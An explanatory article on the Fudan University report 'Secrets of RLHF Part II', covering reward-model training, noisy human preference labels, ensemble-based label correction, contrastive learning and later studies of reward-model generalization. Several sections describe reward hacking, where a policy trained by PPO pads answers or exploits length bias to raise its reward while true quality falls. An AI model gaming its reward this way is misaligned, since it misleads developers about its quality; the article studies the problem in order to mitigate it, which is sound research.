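# Xipeng Qiu and the Fudan report "Secrets of RLHF Part II: Reward Modeling"

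## The report, its authors and the problem it addressed

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, is a technical report on reward models, the networks that stand in for human judgement when developers tune a chatbot by reinforcement learning. Twenty-seven researchers from Fudan University in Shanghai and the surveillance-equipment company Hikvision released it in January 2024. One of them is Xipeng Qiu, the Fudan professor who led the development of MOSS, an early Chinese chatbot. Many of the human judgements used to train reward models are wrong or close to arbitrary, and the team used a vote of ten reward models to deal with them. Reward models also often score text inaccurately when it is unlike their training data. To address this, the team tried contrastive learning as an extra training objective and a retraining method they named MetaRM.

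### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A pre-trained language model can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it to imitate the answers in example conversations. The result is called the SFT model.

The second stage produces the reward model. The SFT model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human annotator marks one "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers collect many thousands of these preference pairs. They take a copy of the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the copy to give higher numbers to answers people would prefer.

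Annotators give choices, though, and the network has to give numbers. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x, it sets the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer to

p = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen answer has a reward of 2 and the rejected one a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted preference is 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

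loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

In the example the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had marked the other answer as chosen, it would be 1.31. The slope of the loss matters more than its size, because the slope determines how far each pair moves the network. The slope equals one minus the probability the network gives to the label, which is 0.27 for the right label and 0.73 for the wrong one. So a wrong label on this pair, which the network already ranks correctly, would move the network nearly three times as far as the right label.

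The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. A raw score therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores from two reward models are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues saw a side effect of this, which they call reward inflation, when they trained an ordinary reward model for more than one pass through the data. The scores rose and the training loss fell, but the gap between chosen and rejected answers hardly changed.

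The third stage is the reinforcement learning itself, for which the team used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The language model in training, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes answers and the reward model scores them, while another network, the critic, estimates what score to expect. When an answer beats the estimate, PPO makes its words more likely in future, and when it falls short, less likely. PPO also keeps each single update small. The quantity it maximizes is not quite the reward model's score:

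total reward = r(x, y) − η · KL(policy ‖ SFT model).

The second term is the KL penalty, which is η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for its own answers have moved from those of the SFT model. With η at 0.05, the value in the MetaRM experiments, a divergence of 10 subtracts 0.5, so an answer with a reward of 2 counts for 1.5. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The team removed it in the experiments on wrong labels and on contrastive learning, to see more clearly how each reward model affected training.

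### Noisy labels and unfamiliar text

PPO trains the policy to increase the reward model's score, whatever that score measures. If annotators slightly preferred longer answers and the reward model learned this preference, the policy can increase its reward by padding its answers, even as they get no better or get worse. Gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal in this way is called reward hacking, or over-optimization.

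Distribution shift, a difference between the text a reward model scores and the text it was trained on, makes such errors more likely. Some shift is unavoidable in RLHF because the reward model is trained on the SFT model's answers, then scores answers from a policy that PPO keeps changing. New kinds of prompts also cause it. Developers can collect new human comparisons after every round of training, but that is expensive, and avoiding the expense was part of the motive for MetaRM.

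The other problem is in the labels from the start, because people often disagree about which response is better. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons on average, and that OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another on 72.6%, give or take 1.5 points. Random choices between two responses would agree 50% of the time. The Anthropic figure is more relevant here because it comes from the paper that introduced HH-RLHF, the data on which the Fudan team trained most of its reward models.

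If every pair has a right answer, and two annotators miss it equally often and independently, then 63% agreement means that each is wrong about one time in four, and 72.6% means about one time in six. These are rough estimates, and the assumption that every pair has a right answer is questionable. The team makes this assumption openly, treating human choices as a noisy view of underlying truths. But two people may disagree because they want different things from an assistant, not because one of them made a mistake, and an agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

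### Part I

The team studied PPO before it turned to reward models. In July 2023 Zheng, Dou and colleagues published *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), which examined why PPO training of language models so often fails. They concluded that the key was constraining how far the policy moves, and combined the tricks that worked into a version called PPO-max, which they tried on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. They also advised monitoring the length of the answers, their perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to a language model) and the KL divergence, because these are better signs of unstable training than the reward is. Jiqizhixin's *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了* (2023), a Chinese trade-press account, reports that human judges comparing answers to harmful English prompts preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%. On ordinary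 requests for help the margin was much smaller, 44% to 30%. Rui Zheng, the first author, told Jiqizhixin that the quality of the reward model limits how well the trained model can perform, and that the group would look for better reward models, which led to Part II. Part I won a best paper award at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on instruction tuning, according to the team's code repository, *MOSS-RLHF* (2023).

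### Who wrote it, and Qiu's part

Part II lists 27 authors, with Qiu 24th. The first four, Binghai Wang, Rui Zheng, Lu Chen and Yan Liu, contributed equally and appear in random order. The corresponding authors are Zheng, Tao Gui and Qi Zhang. Jiqizhixin credited Part I to Gui and Zhang's group within Fudan's natural language processing lab. Xuanjing Huang, the 25th author, describes herself as the head of the whole lab. Later papers extended parts of the work, among them a separate MetaRM paper, a paper at EMNLP 2024 and WorldPM, a study of preference models at larger scale. Qiu is not an author of any of these. The report therefore cannot be taken as a statement of Qiu's personal views.

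The names are easy to confuse because the code for both reports is in the MOSS-RLHF repository, under the OpenLMLab account, and MOSS is Qiu's project. Qiu is a professor at Fudan's School of Computer Science. Lin (2023), in the China Daily article *Professor*, described him as the leader of the MOSS team, which then consisted of Qiu and eight students. The team opened its chatbot to public testing on 20 February 2023. Qiu now leads OpenMOSS, a research group under the Shanghai Innovation Institution that works closely with Fudan.

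Public remarks by Qiu on alignment or reward design are hard to find. On other subjects, he told Lin that artificial general intelligence would arrive in "maybe five to 10 years", and he argued in SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023) that the public should pay more attention to MOSS's ability to comprehend, learn and think than to its store of facts.

The MOSS paper is better evidence, and it favors an alternative to RLHF. In *MOSS*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), with Qiu as last and corresponding author, called RLHF "practically hard to tune" and objected to the amount of computing PPO needs. They did train a preference model, which is another term for a reward model, but used GPT-4 instead of human annotators. They used the model's scores to tag 100,000 conversations with a quality from 0 to 100, fine-tuned MOSS on the tagged text, and then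 always prompted it for quality 100. By their account, this worked about as well as their own PPO run. Only four people are named on both this paper and Part II: Qiu, Huang, Yu-Gang Jiang and Hang Yan, a doctoral student of Qiu's.

In the MOSS paper, Sun and colleagues found that even strong public models had difficulty telling apart the quality of two answers from the same SFT model. So they built their pairs from the outputs of six models of very different strength, and their preference model picked the winner in 96.6% of validation pairs. They attributed that accuracy to the large gaps in quality. Some of the label noise in ordinary preference data therefore probably comes from asking people to choose between answers of nearly equal quality. The MOSS method avoids this, but it teaches the model little about the fine distinctions a reward model needs to make once the policy is good.

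### The common set-up and what the team released

All the main experiments in Part II start from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight language model. For dialogue, the team trained an SFT model on 96,000 filtered conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT. The preference pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, with 10% held out for validation. The MetaRM experiments added a summarization task built on Reddit TL;DR, a collection of 123,169 posts with human-written summaries, for which annotators had also compared pairs of generated summaries. The team tested MetaRM on unfamiliar prompts from Oasst1 for helpfulness and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness. They trained reward models for one pass through the data and ran PPO for 2,000 iterations, all on a single machine with eight A100 GPUs.

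To compare finished chatbots, the team had judges choose between two models' answers to 100 helpfulness prompts and 100 harmlessness prompts, without telling them which model wrote which. With 100 prompts, a win rate near one half has a sampling error of about ten points either way, so small differences between methods could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 did most of the judging because human judges cost more. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with their human judges 91% of the time and that the humans agreed with one another 93% of the time. Both rates are far above the 63% and 72.6% for preference labels, but these judges were comparing answers from differently trained models, which is presumably easier than ranking two answers from one model.

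"Secrets of RLHF Part II" states, "Innovation in methods is not our primary focus." Its authors prioritized practicality, using simple analyses and common algorithms. They published many training curves because they thought other groups tend to skip such details and show only outstanding results. They acknowledged that their evaluation was incomplete and not fully rigorous, that they had kept to fixed model sizes, and that they had collected no new preference data.

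The report appeared on 12 January 2024. Three days later the team added the code for training reward models to *MOSS-RLHF* and released an annotated copy of HH-RLHF. According to the *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned*, the copy holds 151,000 training pairs and 17,000 validation pairs. Each pair includes the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers, averaged across the ensemble of reward models, as well as the spread of that gap and each model's scores. The validation pairs also include GPT-4's choice where available. Other researchers can use this data to check the team's judgement of which labels are wrong without retraining the ensemble.

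## Finding and correcting wrong preference labels

The Fudan team had no independent record of which labels in HH-RLHF were wrong, so it looked for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. If most annotators favor answers that address the question, a reward model trained on all the pairs learns that pattern. When one annotator chooses an answer that ignores the question, the model tends to score the rejected answer higher. In Part II, the team used ten reward models to check the labels, then tried several ways of training a new reward model on the results. Wang, Zheng and colleagues developed the method further in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (EMNLP 2024).

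### The vote

All ten reward models start from the same weights and train on the same pairs. Only the order of the pairs differs. For each pair, model number m gives a gap:

d_m = r_m(x, chosen) − r_m(x, rejected).

The mean of the ten gaps is the pair's preference strength, μ, and their standard deviation measures how much the models disagree. The team averaged gaps rather than raw scores because raw scores from different models are not comparable.

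Three pairs from the EMNLP paper show the range of preference strengths. In the first, a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. This pair has a strength of −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75, so all ten models must have scored the rejected answer higher. In the second, a user wanted help with a running routine, and both answers were short questions asking for details. Its strength is 0.0027. In the third, which has a strength of 9.16, a user asked for a singer's home address, and the annotator chose a refusal over an answer that gave an address.

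About 25% of the HH-RLHF training pairs have a negative strength, compared with about 15% in the summarization data. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the error rate of roughly one in four implied by annotator agreement. The ten models were trained on these labels but still contradicted a quarter of them, presumably because they had not trained long enough to memorize them. If the models had memorized every label, every pair would have a positive gap, and the vote would not reveal any wrong labels.

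To check the ten models' vote, the team had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which had not been used to train the models. They sorted the pairs by strength and divided them into groups of 500. The original label matched GPT-4's choice for 16.4% of pairs in the weakest group, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 95.6% in the strongest. Reversing every label in the weakest group would raise its agreement with GPT-4 to 83.6%, while doing the same in the group nearest zero would lower agreement to 45.6%. But 500 pairs are only about 3% of the validation set. Many more pairs have a negative strength, and the evidence that their labels are wrong gets weaker as the strength approaches zero.

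The team also sorted the training set by strength, divided it into tenths and trained a reward model from scratch on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two got about half the pairs right. The other six tenths all produced models that beat chance, although the strongest tenth did not produce the best one. Its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting to easy examples. When the team flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths, those pairs became about as useful as normal data.

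The experiment cannot establish that the lowest-ranked labels were mistakes. The team picked those pairs because their labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, and most of the validation labels follow that pattern. A model trained only on those labels would therefore score below chance on the validation set even if every label correctly recorded the preference of someone with unusual tastes.

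### From strength to training loss

The simplest correction is label flipping, which swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in the pairs with the lowest strength. Label smoothing is a milder version. Writing p for the probability that the new reward model gives to the annotator's choice, the loss becomes

loss = −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p).

This is the ordinary loss when α is 0, and the same loss with the label flipped when α is 1. When α is 0.1, the loss is smallest at p = 90%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2. The ordinary loss, however, keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model can always reduce it by becoming more confident, including about wrong labels.

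The paper uses α inconsistently. For the strongest tenth it sets α to 0.8, which under this formula would put most of the weight on the reversed label. There α presumably means the weight on the original label.

The third tool, the adaptive margin, asks for a larger gap where the preference is stronger. In print the loss is

loss = −[log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) − μ].

This formula cannot do what the team wanted. The strength μ comes from the ten earlier models, so it is a fixed number while the new model trains. Adding a fixed number to the loss changes its size but not its slope, and training would proceed exactly as it does without a margin. Meta's researchers had used a margin for Llama 2, based on annotators' ratings of how much better the chosen answer was, and they placed it inside the logistic function:

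loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − margin).

The Fudan team's training curves differ with and without the margin, so its code probably used this form, and the printed equation is probably a mistake.

When the new model's gap on a pair is 1, the slope of the loss without a margin is 0.27. A margin of 2 raises the slope to 0.73, so the model learns more from the pair, and a margin of −2 cuts it to 0.05. A negative margin can thus remove nearly all of a suspect pair's influence, but it never reverses the direction of learning. This fits the team's finding that a margin alone does not stop the model from learning noise, and that accuracy can still fall late in training.

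The EMNLP paper's preferred method, label smoothing using adaptive margin (LSAM), derives a separate target for each pair from its strength:

target = σ(μ), loss = −target · log p − (1 − target) · log(1 − p).

The loss is smallest when p equals the target, which happens when the new model's gap equals μ. For the studying pair the target is 0.003, so the loss almost reverses the label. For the running pair it is 0.501, so the loss is smallest when the two rewards are nearly equal. For the pair about the singer's address it is 0.9999, which is close to an ordinary label.

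LSAM's loss does not depend directly on which response the annotator chose, a consequence the paper does not discuss. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" changes the sign of both μ and the new model's gap, so the loss stays the same. The human labels affect the new model only through the ten earlier models. In effect, LSAM trains one reward model to copy the average of those ten, which is called distillation, so the new model also learns any error they share.

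### Effects on the trained chatbots

The ordinary reward model's validation accuracy peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then dropped noticeably, while accuracy with label flipping or LSAM stayed level. The ordinary model had the higher peak on the original validation labels. The team attributed this to fitting noise, because the advantage disappeared on labels from GPT-4. These differences were a few percentage points at most.

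One pass through the training pairs takes about 4,700 steps, so the drop happens during the second pass. The team took every reward model for PPO from the end of the first pass, so later overfitting cannot explain much of the difference between the resulting chatbots.

In Part II, the team ran PPO without the KL penalty, and training was steadier with the corrected reward models than with the ordinary one. For the EMNLP paper, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare each chatbot with the vanilla PPO one on 100 prompts per task. The table gives wins and losses, and the rest were ties.

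| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22 won, 6 lost | 21 won, 21 lost | 65 won, 25 lost | 49 won, 36 lost |
| Label flipping | 66 won, 10 lost | 20 won, 20 lost | 53 won, 42 lost | 53 won, 35 lost |
| Flipping, then margin | 59 won, 6 lost | 28 won, 16 lost | 67 won, 25 lost | 52 won, 34 lost |
| LSAM | 69 won, 7 lost | 24 won, 16 lost | 64 won, 28 lost | 61 won, 34 lost |

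The gain in harmlessness is far too large to be due to chance, and nearly all of it depends on correcting labels, since the margin alone improved harmlessness much less. There was no clear gain in helpfulness. LSAM won 24 comparisons and lost 16, but a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time if the two chatbots were equally helpful. Flipping alone and the margin alone each won as many comparisons as they lost. The team suggested that the wrong labels may be concentrated among the harmful prompts, and that training for harmlessness may conflict with training for helpfulness.

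The pattern reversed on Reddit summaries, where the margin produced most of the improvement and flipping labels barely beat vanilla PPO, as one would expect from data with fewer wrong labels.

All four methods also beat vanilla PPO on two public benchmarks, both judged by GPT-4-family models. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores answers out of ten, LSAM raised the average from 5.82 to 6.32. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, LSAM scored 55.3 against 50 for vanilla PPO, with a margin of error of about one point.

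### Errors the voters share

Ten models that learned from the same labels and started from the same weights can share errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of shared starting weights. At each of three sizes, the team pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model that differed only in the random seed, then fine-tuned each version five times on preference data. The resulting reward models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar text. But when one model picked the best of several sampled answers and the others scored its pick, models from the same pretraining run rated the pick higher than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some errors with the model that made the pick.

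Combining models from different pretraining runs worked better. When the largest reward models chose among sampled summaries, such an ensemble beat the SFT model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for an average individual model. The Fudan ensemble uses models from a single pretraining run.

Even the more varied ensembles had shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data, because the reward models all scored lists highly. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are least reliable on text far from the training data. The Fudan method avoids this hardest case because it uses its ensemble on the training data itself. But a small standard deviation across its ten models still shows only that they learned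 the same thing, which may be wrong.

All ten models could share a bias toward long answers. They would then score the longer answer higher even when an annotator had good reason to choose the shorter one, and flipping those labels would strengthen the bias. On Arena-Hard, the LSAM chatbot's answers averaged 386 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 338 for vanilla PPO. All four corrected methods produced longer answers than vanilla PPO, and they rank in the same order by length on Arena-Hard as by MT-Bench score. This pattern is a reason to suspect length bias but doesn't establish it, because better answers may need more words.

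The evaluation can't easily settle this question because it relies heavily on GPT-4 models. GPT-4 supplied the labels used to validate preference strength and clean the validation set, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the finished chatbots. The team randomized the order of the answers and instructed the judge to ignore length, which reduces the risk of bias. But if the GPT-4 models share the biases of the ten reward models, all of these checks will favor the reward models' vote.

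### Mistakes and minority tastes

A negative strength can also reflect a real difference between people. Suppose 70% of people prefer a direct answer to a certain kind of question, 30% prefer a cautious one, and one person labels each pair. A well-fitted reward model will score the direct answer 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is 0.70. Every pair in which the annotator chose the cautious answer will then have a strength of −0.85, even though none of those labels is a mistake.

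Flipping those labels would turn a 70–30 split into a unanimous one. LSAM represents the minority better because its target for the same pairs is a 30% preference for the cautious answer, which is the true share. But the reward model still ranks the direct answer first, and PPO without a KL penalty will push the policy towards giving it to everyone. A single reward for all users cannot satisfy both groups, even with clean labels.

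Collecting several new labels for each low-scoring pair would help separate careless mistakes from minority tastes. Other labelers should rarely repeat a careless mistake, but a steady fraction of them should share a minority taste. The team collected no new labels, so the share of real mistakes among its negative pairs is unknown.

### How much noise matters, and alternatives to flipping

Measuring the damage from wrong labels requires data whose correct labels are known. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, created such data by treating a large reward model's scores as the truth and corrupting a chosen share of the labels. They trained a small T5 model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. When fewer than 30% of labels were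 wrong, raising that share by ten points lowered the win rate against the SFT model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of labels were wrong, and a stronger KL penalty did not repair the damage from noise.

If about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, the dataset lies where this curve slopes gently, and correcting a tenth of the data should bring a modest gain. The Fudan results on helpfulness fit this expectation, but harmlessness improved by more. This suggests that the wrong harmlessness labels are more systematic than the simulated ones, though the two set-ups differ too much for a firm comparison.

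Gao and colleagues also tried keeping only the pairs with a large difference in true quality. This helped when annotators were more likely to mislabel pairs of similar quality, even though a useful setting of the filter discarded over half the pairs. It did not help when labels were flipped at random, because the filter used only the size of the quality difference, not which answer the label favored. This result is not evidence against the Fudan vote, which compares its own ranking with the label and so can in principle catch a random flip.

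Another Fudan group addressed the problem of a model checking its own training data. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models using collaborative reward modeling (CRM). In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels best match its own predictions, and the other model trains on that selection. CRM skips the remaining pairs for that update and doesn't flip any labels. Training moves from easy pairs to harder ones over successive passes.

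With HH-RLHF as training data and no added noise, CRM raised accuracy from 68.1% to 72.4% on held-out pairs and from 66.5% to 77.6% on RewardBench, a separate test set for reward models. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels at random, the gain shrank to about one point on held-out pairs but was still almost ten on RewardBench. They expected a version in which each model filtered its own data to do worse, because such a model tends to confirm its own errors, and it did. But two models that learn from the same labels can still share a mistake, and CRM needs an estimate of the noise rate to decide how many pairs to keep.

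The approach in *DORM* (2025), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Amazon, is to change how much each example counts. It starts from the weight

w = exp(u − γq),

where u is the model's uncertainty about an example, q is the disagreement between its prediction and the human rating, and γ sets the balance. To estimate u, the group runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its predictions vary. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a separate, high-quality validation set. An example the model is unsure about gets more weight, on the theory that it has more to teach, while LSAM would ask for nearly equal rewards on a close pair. With only 50,000 examples, DORM produced a 12-billion-parameter reward model that scored 90.5% on RewardBench, level with a model trained on at least ten times as much data. The validation set gives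 DORM something the Fudan vote lacks, a source of correction outside the noisy labels, but it also makes the result depend on whose judgements went into that set.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) applied outside correction on a much larger scale. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. Human annotators checked a small part under strict rules, using search engines to check factual claims and running code to test it. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. For most of the data, the team relied on agreement with reward models from the earlier rounds, including one trained only on human-verified labels.

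The final reward models use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with no margin or smoothing, and the best 8-billion-parameter version beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also compared existing reward models built on Google's Gemma-2-27B and found that those with modified losses had lower average scores than the original, though they limit this result to that family. They saw further gains when they flipped the labels of the discarded pairs and trained on those pairs as well. They call this finding purely empirical and caution that not all the discarded labels were wrong, because people's preferences vary and sometimes conflict.

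## Contrastive learning and later tests of generalization

Even with correct labels, a reward model may fail to tell two similar answers apart. Wang and colleagues plotted the features of their ordinary reward model, which are the numbers it computes for each response before its last layer turns them into a reward. The features of chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily. The team took this as a sign that the model missed subtle differences, and added an objective from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one item and different features to different items. They hoped this would also help the model generalize better to unfamiliar text.

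### SimCSE and SwAV

The simpler of the two methods they tried, SimCSE, passes the same text through the network twice. Dropout switches off a random 5% of the network's units on each pass, so the two sets of features differ slightly. The loss for text i is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(h_i, h′_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(h_i, h′_j) / τ) ],

where h and h′ are the features from the two passes and the sum runs over every text in the batch, including i itself. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

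Suppose τ is 0.1 and a chosen response has a similarity of 0.9 to its own second copy, 0.8 to the rejected response for the same prompt and 0.1 to a response about something else. The loss is 0.31, and nearly all of it comes from the rejected response. If training lowers that similarity from 0.8 to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02. Training therefore mainly separates different texts that the network represents similarly.

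SwAV also starts with two altered copies but compares them through clusters. The network learns reference points, called prototypes, and assigns each copy to the prototypes it most resembles. It then has to predict the assignment of one copy from the features of the other, which is possible only if both sets of features capture the same information.

The team applied each method in two ways, contrasting either the responses themselves or the differences between their features, taken as chosen minus rejected and the reverse. The motive for using differences is clear, since the last layer is linear and the reward gap therefore depends only on the difference between the two responses' features. But this option conflicts with SimCSE. The reward loss trains the differences from all pairs to point towards higher reward, while SimCSE pushes differences from separate pairs apart. A network with thousands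 of features can accommodate both, though the conflict may make training harder.

In every version, the contrastive loss is an addition to the ordinary one:

total loss = reward loss + β · contrastive loss.

The team set β to 1 for SimCSE, 0.1 for SwAV on responses and 0.5 for SwAV on differences.

### A small improvement with an uncertain cause

During PPO, the contrastive reward models produced steadier rewards than the ordinary reward model, though reward hacking can also raise rewards steadily. The judges rated the resulting chatbots slightly better, and SimCSE applied directly to responses did best overall. An advantage this small could be due to chance.

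If the improvement is real, the contrastive loss may not be its only cause. The contrastive models trained on batches of 16 pairs, while the others trained on batches of 32. The contrastive models also used dropout, which can reduce overfitting by itself, and the team did not report a model trained with dropout but no contrastive loss.

The plot of features adds little evidence. The team made it with t-SNE, which reduces long lists of numbers to a two-dimensional map that keeps close neighbors together but distorts larger distances. A reward model can rank pairs correctly even if chosen and rejected answers overlap in such a map. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers to one prompt score 1.1 and 1.0, and those to another score 5.1 and 5.0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, although the two groups overlap almost completely across the whole dataset. The overlap decreased after SimCSE training,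 but a loss that pushes different texts apart could produce that change without improving the rewards.

SimCSE's loss also doesn't depend on which response is better, so swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair would leave it unchanged. SimCSE can separate a polite answer from a rude one, but it separates two equally good answers with different wording just as readily. Only the reward loss, with its noisy labels, determines which of the separated features should raise the reward.

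### Tests on other preference data

A more direct test of generalization is to train on one collection of preferences and measure accuracy on others. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested several methods this way, including margins and label smoothing, in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They suspected that ordinary training damages useful features, because the new reward layer starts with random weights and early training adjusts the rest of the network to fit those weights.

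Their own method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the language model's word-predicting layer, which developers usually discard, alongside the reward layer. The network learns to score responses and, with a small weight, to keep generating text. In the simplest version, which worked best overall, the network learns to make the chosen responses more probable. An experiment with only 8,000 training pairs supports the suspicion about damaged features. On HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a model with frozen features got 68.8% of comparisons right, one with trainable features got 65.1%, and GRM got 71.9%.

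Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, later ran the same tests with a method called BNRM. It calculates the reward as

r = θ · Φ,

where θ measures how strongly a response shows each of many learned factors and Φ holds the weight of each factor for all responses. Neither can be negative, and training favors solutions in which most entries are close to zero. The intention is that a misleading factor, such as one that tracks length, ends up with almost no weight. BNRM also represents θ and Φ as probability distributions, to account for uncertainty.

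The table shows percentage accuracy on HHH-Alignment for models trained on Unified-Feedback, a large merged collection of preference data. Gemma 2B and the newer Gemma 2 2B are small open models from Google.

| Reward model | Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3 | 73.4 | 86.4 |
| Margin | 69.8 | 75.0 | 85.9 |
| Label smoothing | 68.8 | 72.1 | 85.4 |
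| Ensemble of three | 72.2 | 76.8 | 83.9 |
| GRM | 78.7 | 79.8 | 88.2 |
| BNRM | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.2 |

HHH-Alignment has only about 220 comparisons, so differences of a point or two mean little. But on Gemma 2B the advantages of GRM and BNRM are large, and GRM with 40,000 pairs beat the ordinary model with ten times as many. In the last column, the ordinary model built on Gemma 2 2B equalled the best BNRM result on the older base, so changing the base model improved accuracy as much as the best new method did. BNRM only tied with GRM on the newer base.

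Margins and smoothing did not help consistently. On RewardBench, with 40,000 training pairs, a margin raised Gemma 2B's average score from 64.5 to 66.1, but smoothing lowered it to 61.1. With the larger Mistral 7B, the margin lowered the average from 68.2 to 62.8, but smoothing raised it to 72.1.

Yang and colleagues did not replicate the Fudan corrections exactly, so these results do not refute them. Yang's team smoothed every label by 0.1, whereas the Fudan team targeted pairs that its ten-model vote had marked as suspect. Yang's team also took its margins from scores supplied with the dataset. Its printed smoothing formula appears to be wrong, because the two terms combine into the ordinary loss multiplied by 0.8, which would not smooth anything. The code probably differs from the formula, since the smoothed Gemma 2B model scored 12 points above the ordinary one on RewardBench's reasoning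 questions after training on 400,000 pairs. Neither group tested a contrastive reward model, so these comparisons do not measure whether SimCSE helps on unfamiliar preference data.

Yang and colleagues also tested reward models during PPO. They treated a 7-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth, used it to label 20,000 pairs, and trained new reward models of 2 and 7 billion parameters on those labels. When they ran PPO without a KL penalty against the ordinary versions, the reward kept rising while the ground-truth score soon began to fall. With GRM, both scores rose. GRM also remained robust when they flipped 25% of the labels at random. The Fudan team's PPO curves for contrastive learning include no comparable ground-truth score, so they cannot reveal this kind of failure.

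A gain on one test may also disappear on another. Duan and colleagues used RM-Bench, which includes hard cases where the worse answer is longer and better formatted. With 40,000 training pairs and Gemma 2B, the ordinary model ranked only 33.6% of the hard cases correctly, well below chance, and GRM scored 32.0% despite its large lead on HHH-Alignment. BNRM did better and relied less on length. The correlation between length and reward on these cases was 0.12 for BNRM, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model.

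### Scaling up the data

Binghai Wang, one of Part II's joint first authors, later took a different approach to poor generalization, using far more preference data. He led the work on *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) while an intern on Alibaba's Qwen team. The team built 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Each pair contained two replies to the same question, and the reply with more net votes was marked as chosen. The team trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in one pass over the data, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

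The forum data transferred surprisingly well. In a preliminary test with 800,000 pairs and a 7-billion-parameter model, training on StackExchange gave 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training only on pairs from the mathematics forum gave 83.3%, although most of the test does not involve mathematics.

The effect of scale depended on the kind of judgement. At every model size, more data made the models steadily better at detecting answers that contained planted errors or were well written but off topic. On questions with a checkable answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve, the 7-billion-parameter one improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the 72-billion-parameter one improved on all of them. On subjective preferences, which the team measured with votes from users of the website Chatbot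 Arena, ratings from trained annotators and labels from GPT-4, the test loss soon levelled off or even rose.

The team attributes this mainly to style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of validation pairs where the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% where it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level while accuracy on the second slowly rose. So the model first learned that longer answers usually win, and needed much more data to learn when they don't. As it became less dependent on length, it agreed less with judges who favor long answers. Controlling for length and formatting restored the 72-billion-parameter model's advantage over the smaller ones on most subjective tests, but more training data still brought no improvement. The team suspects that forum votes also conflict with particular judges' tastes in other ways.

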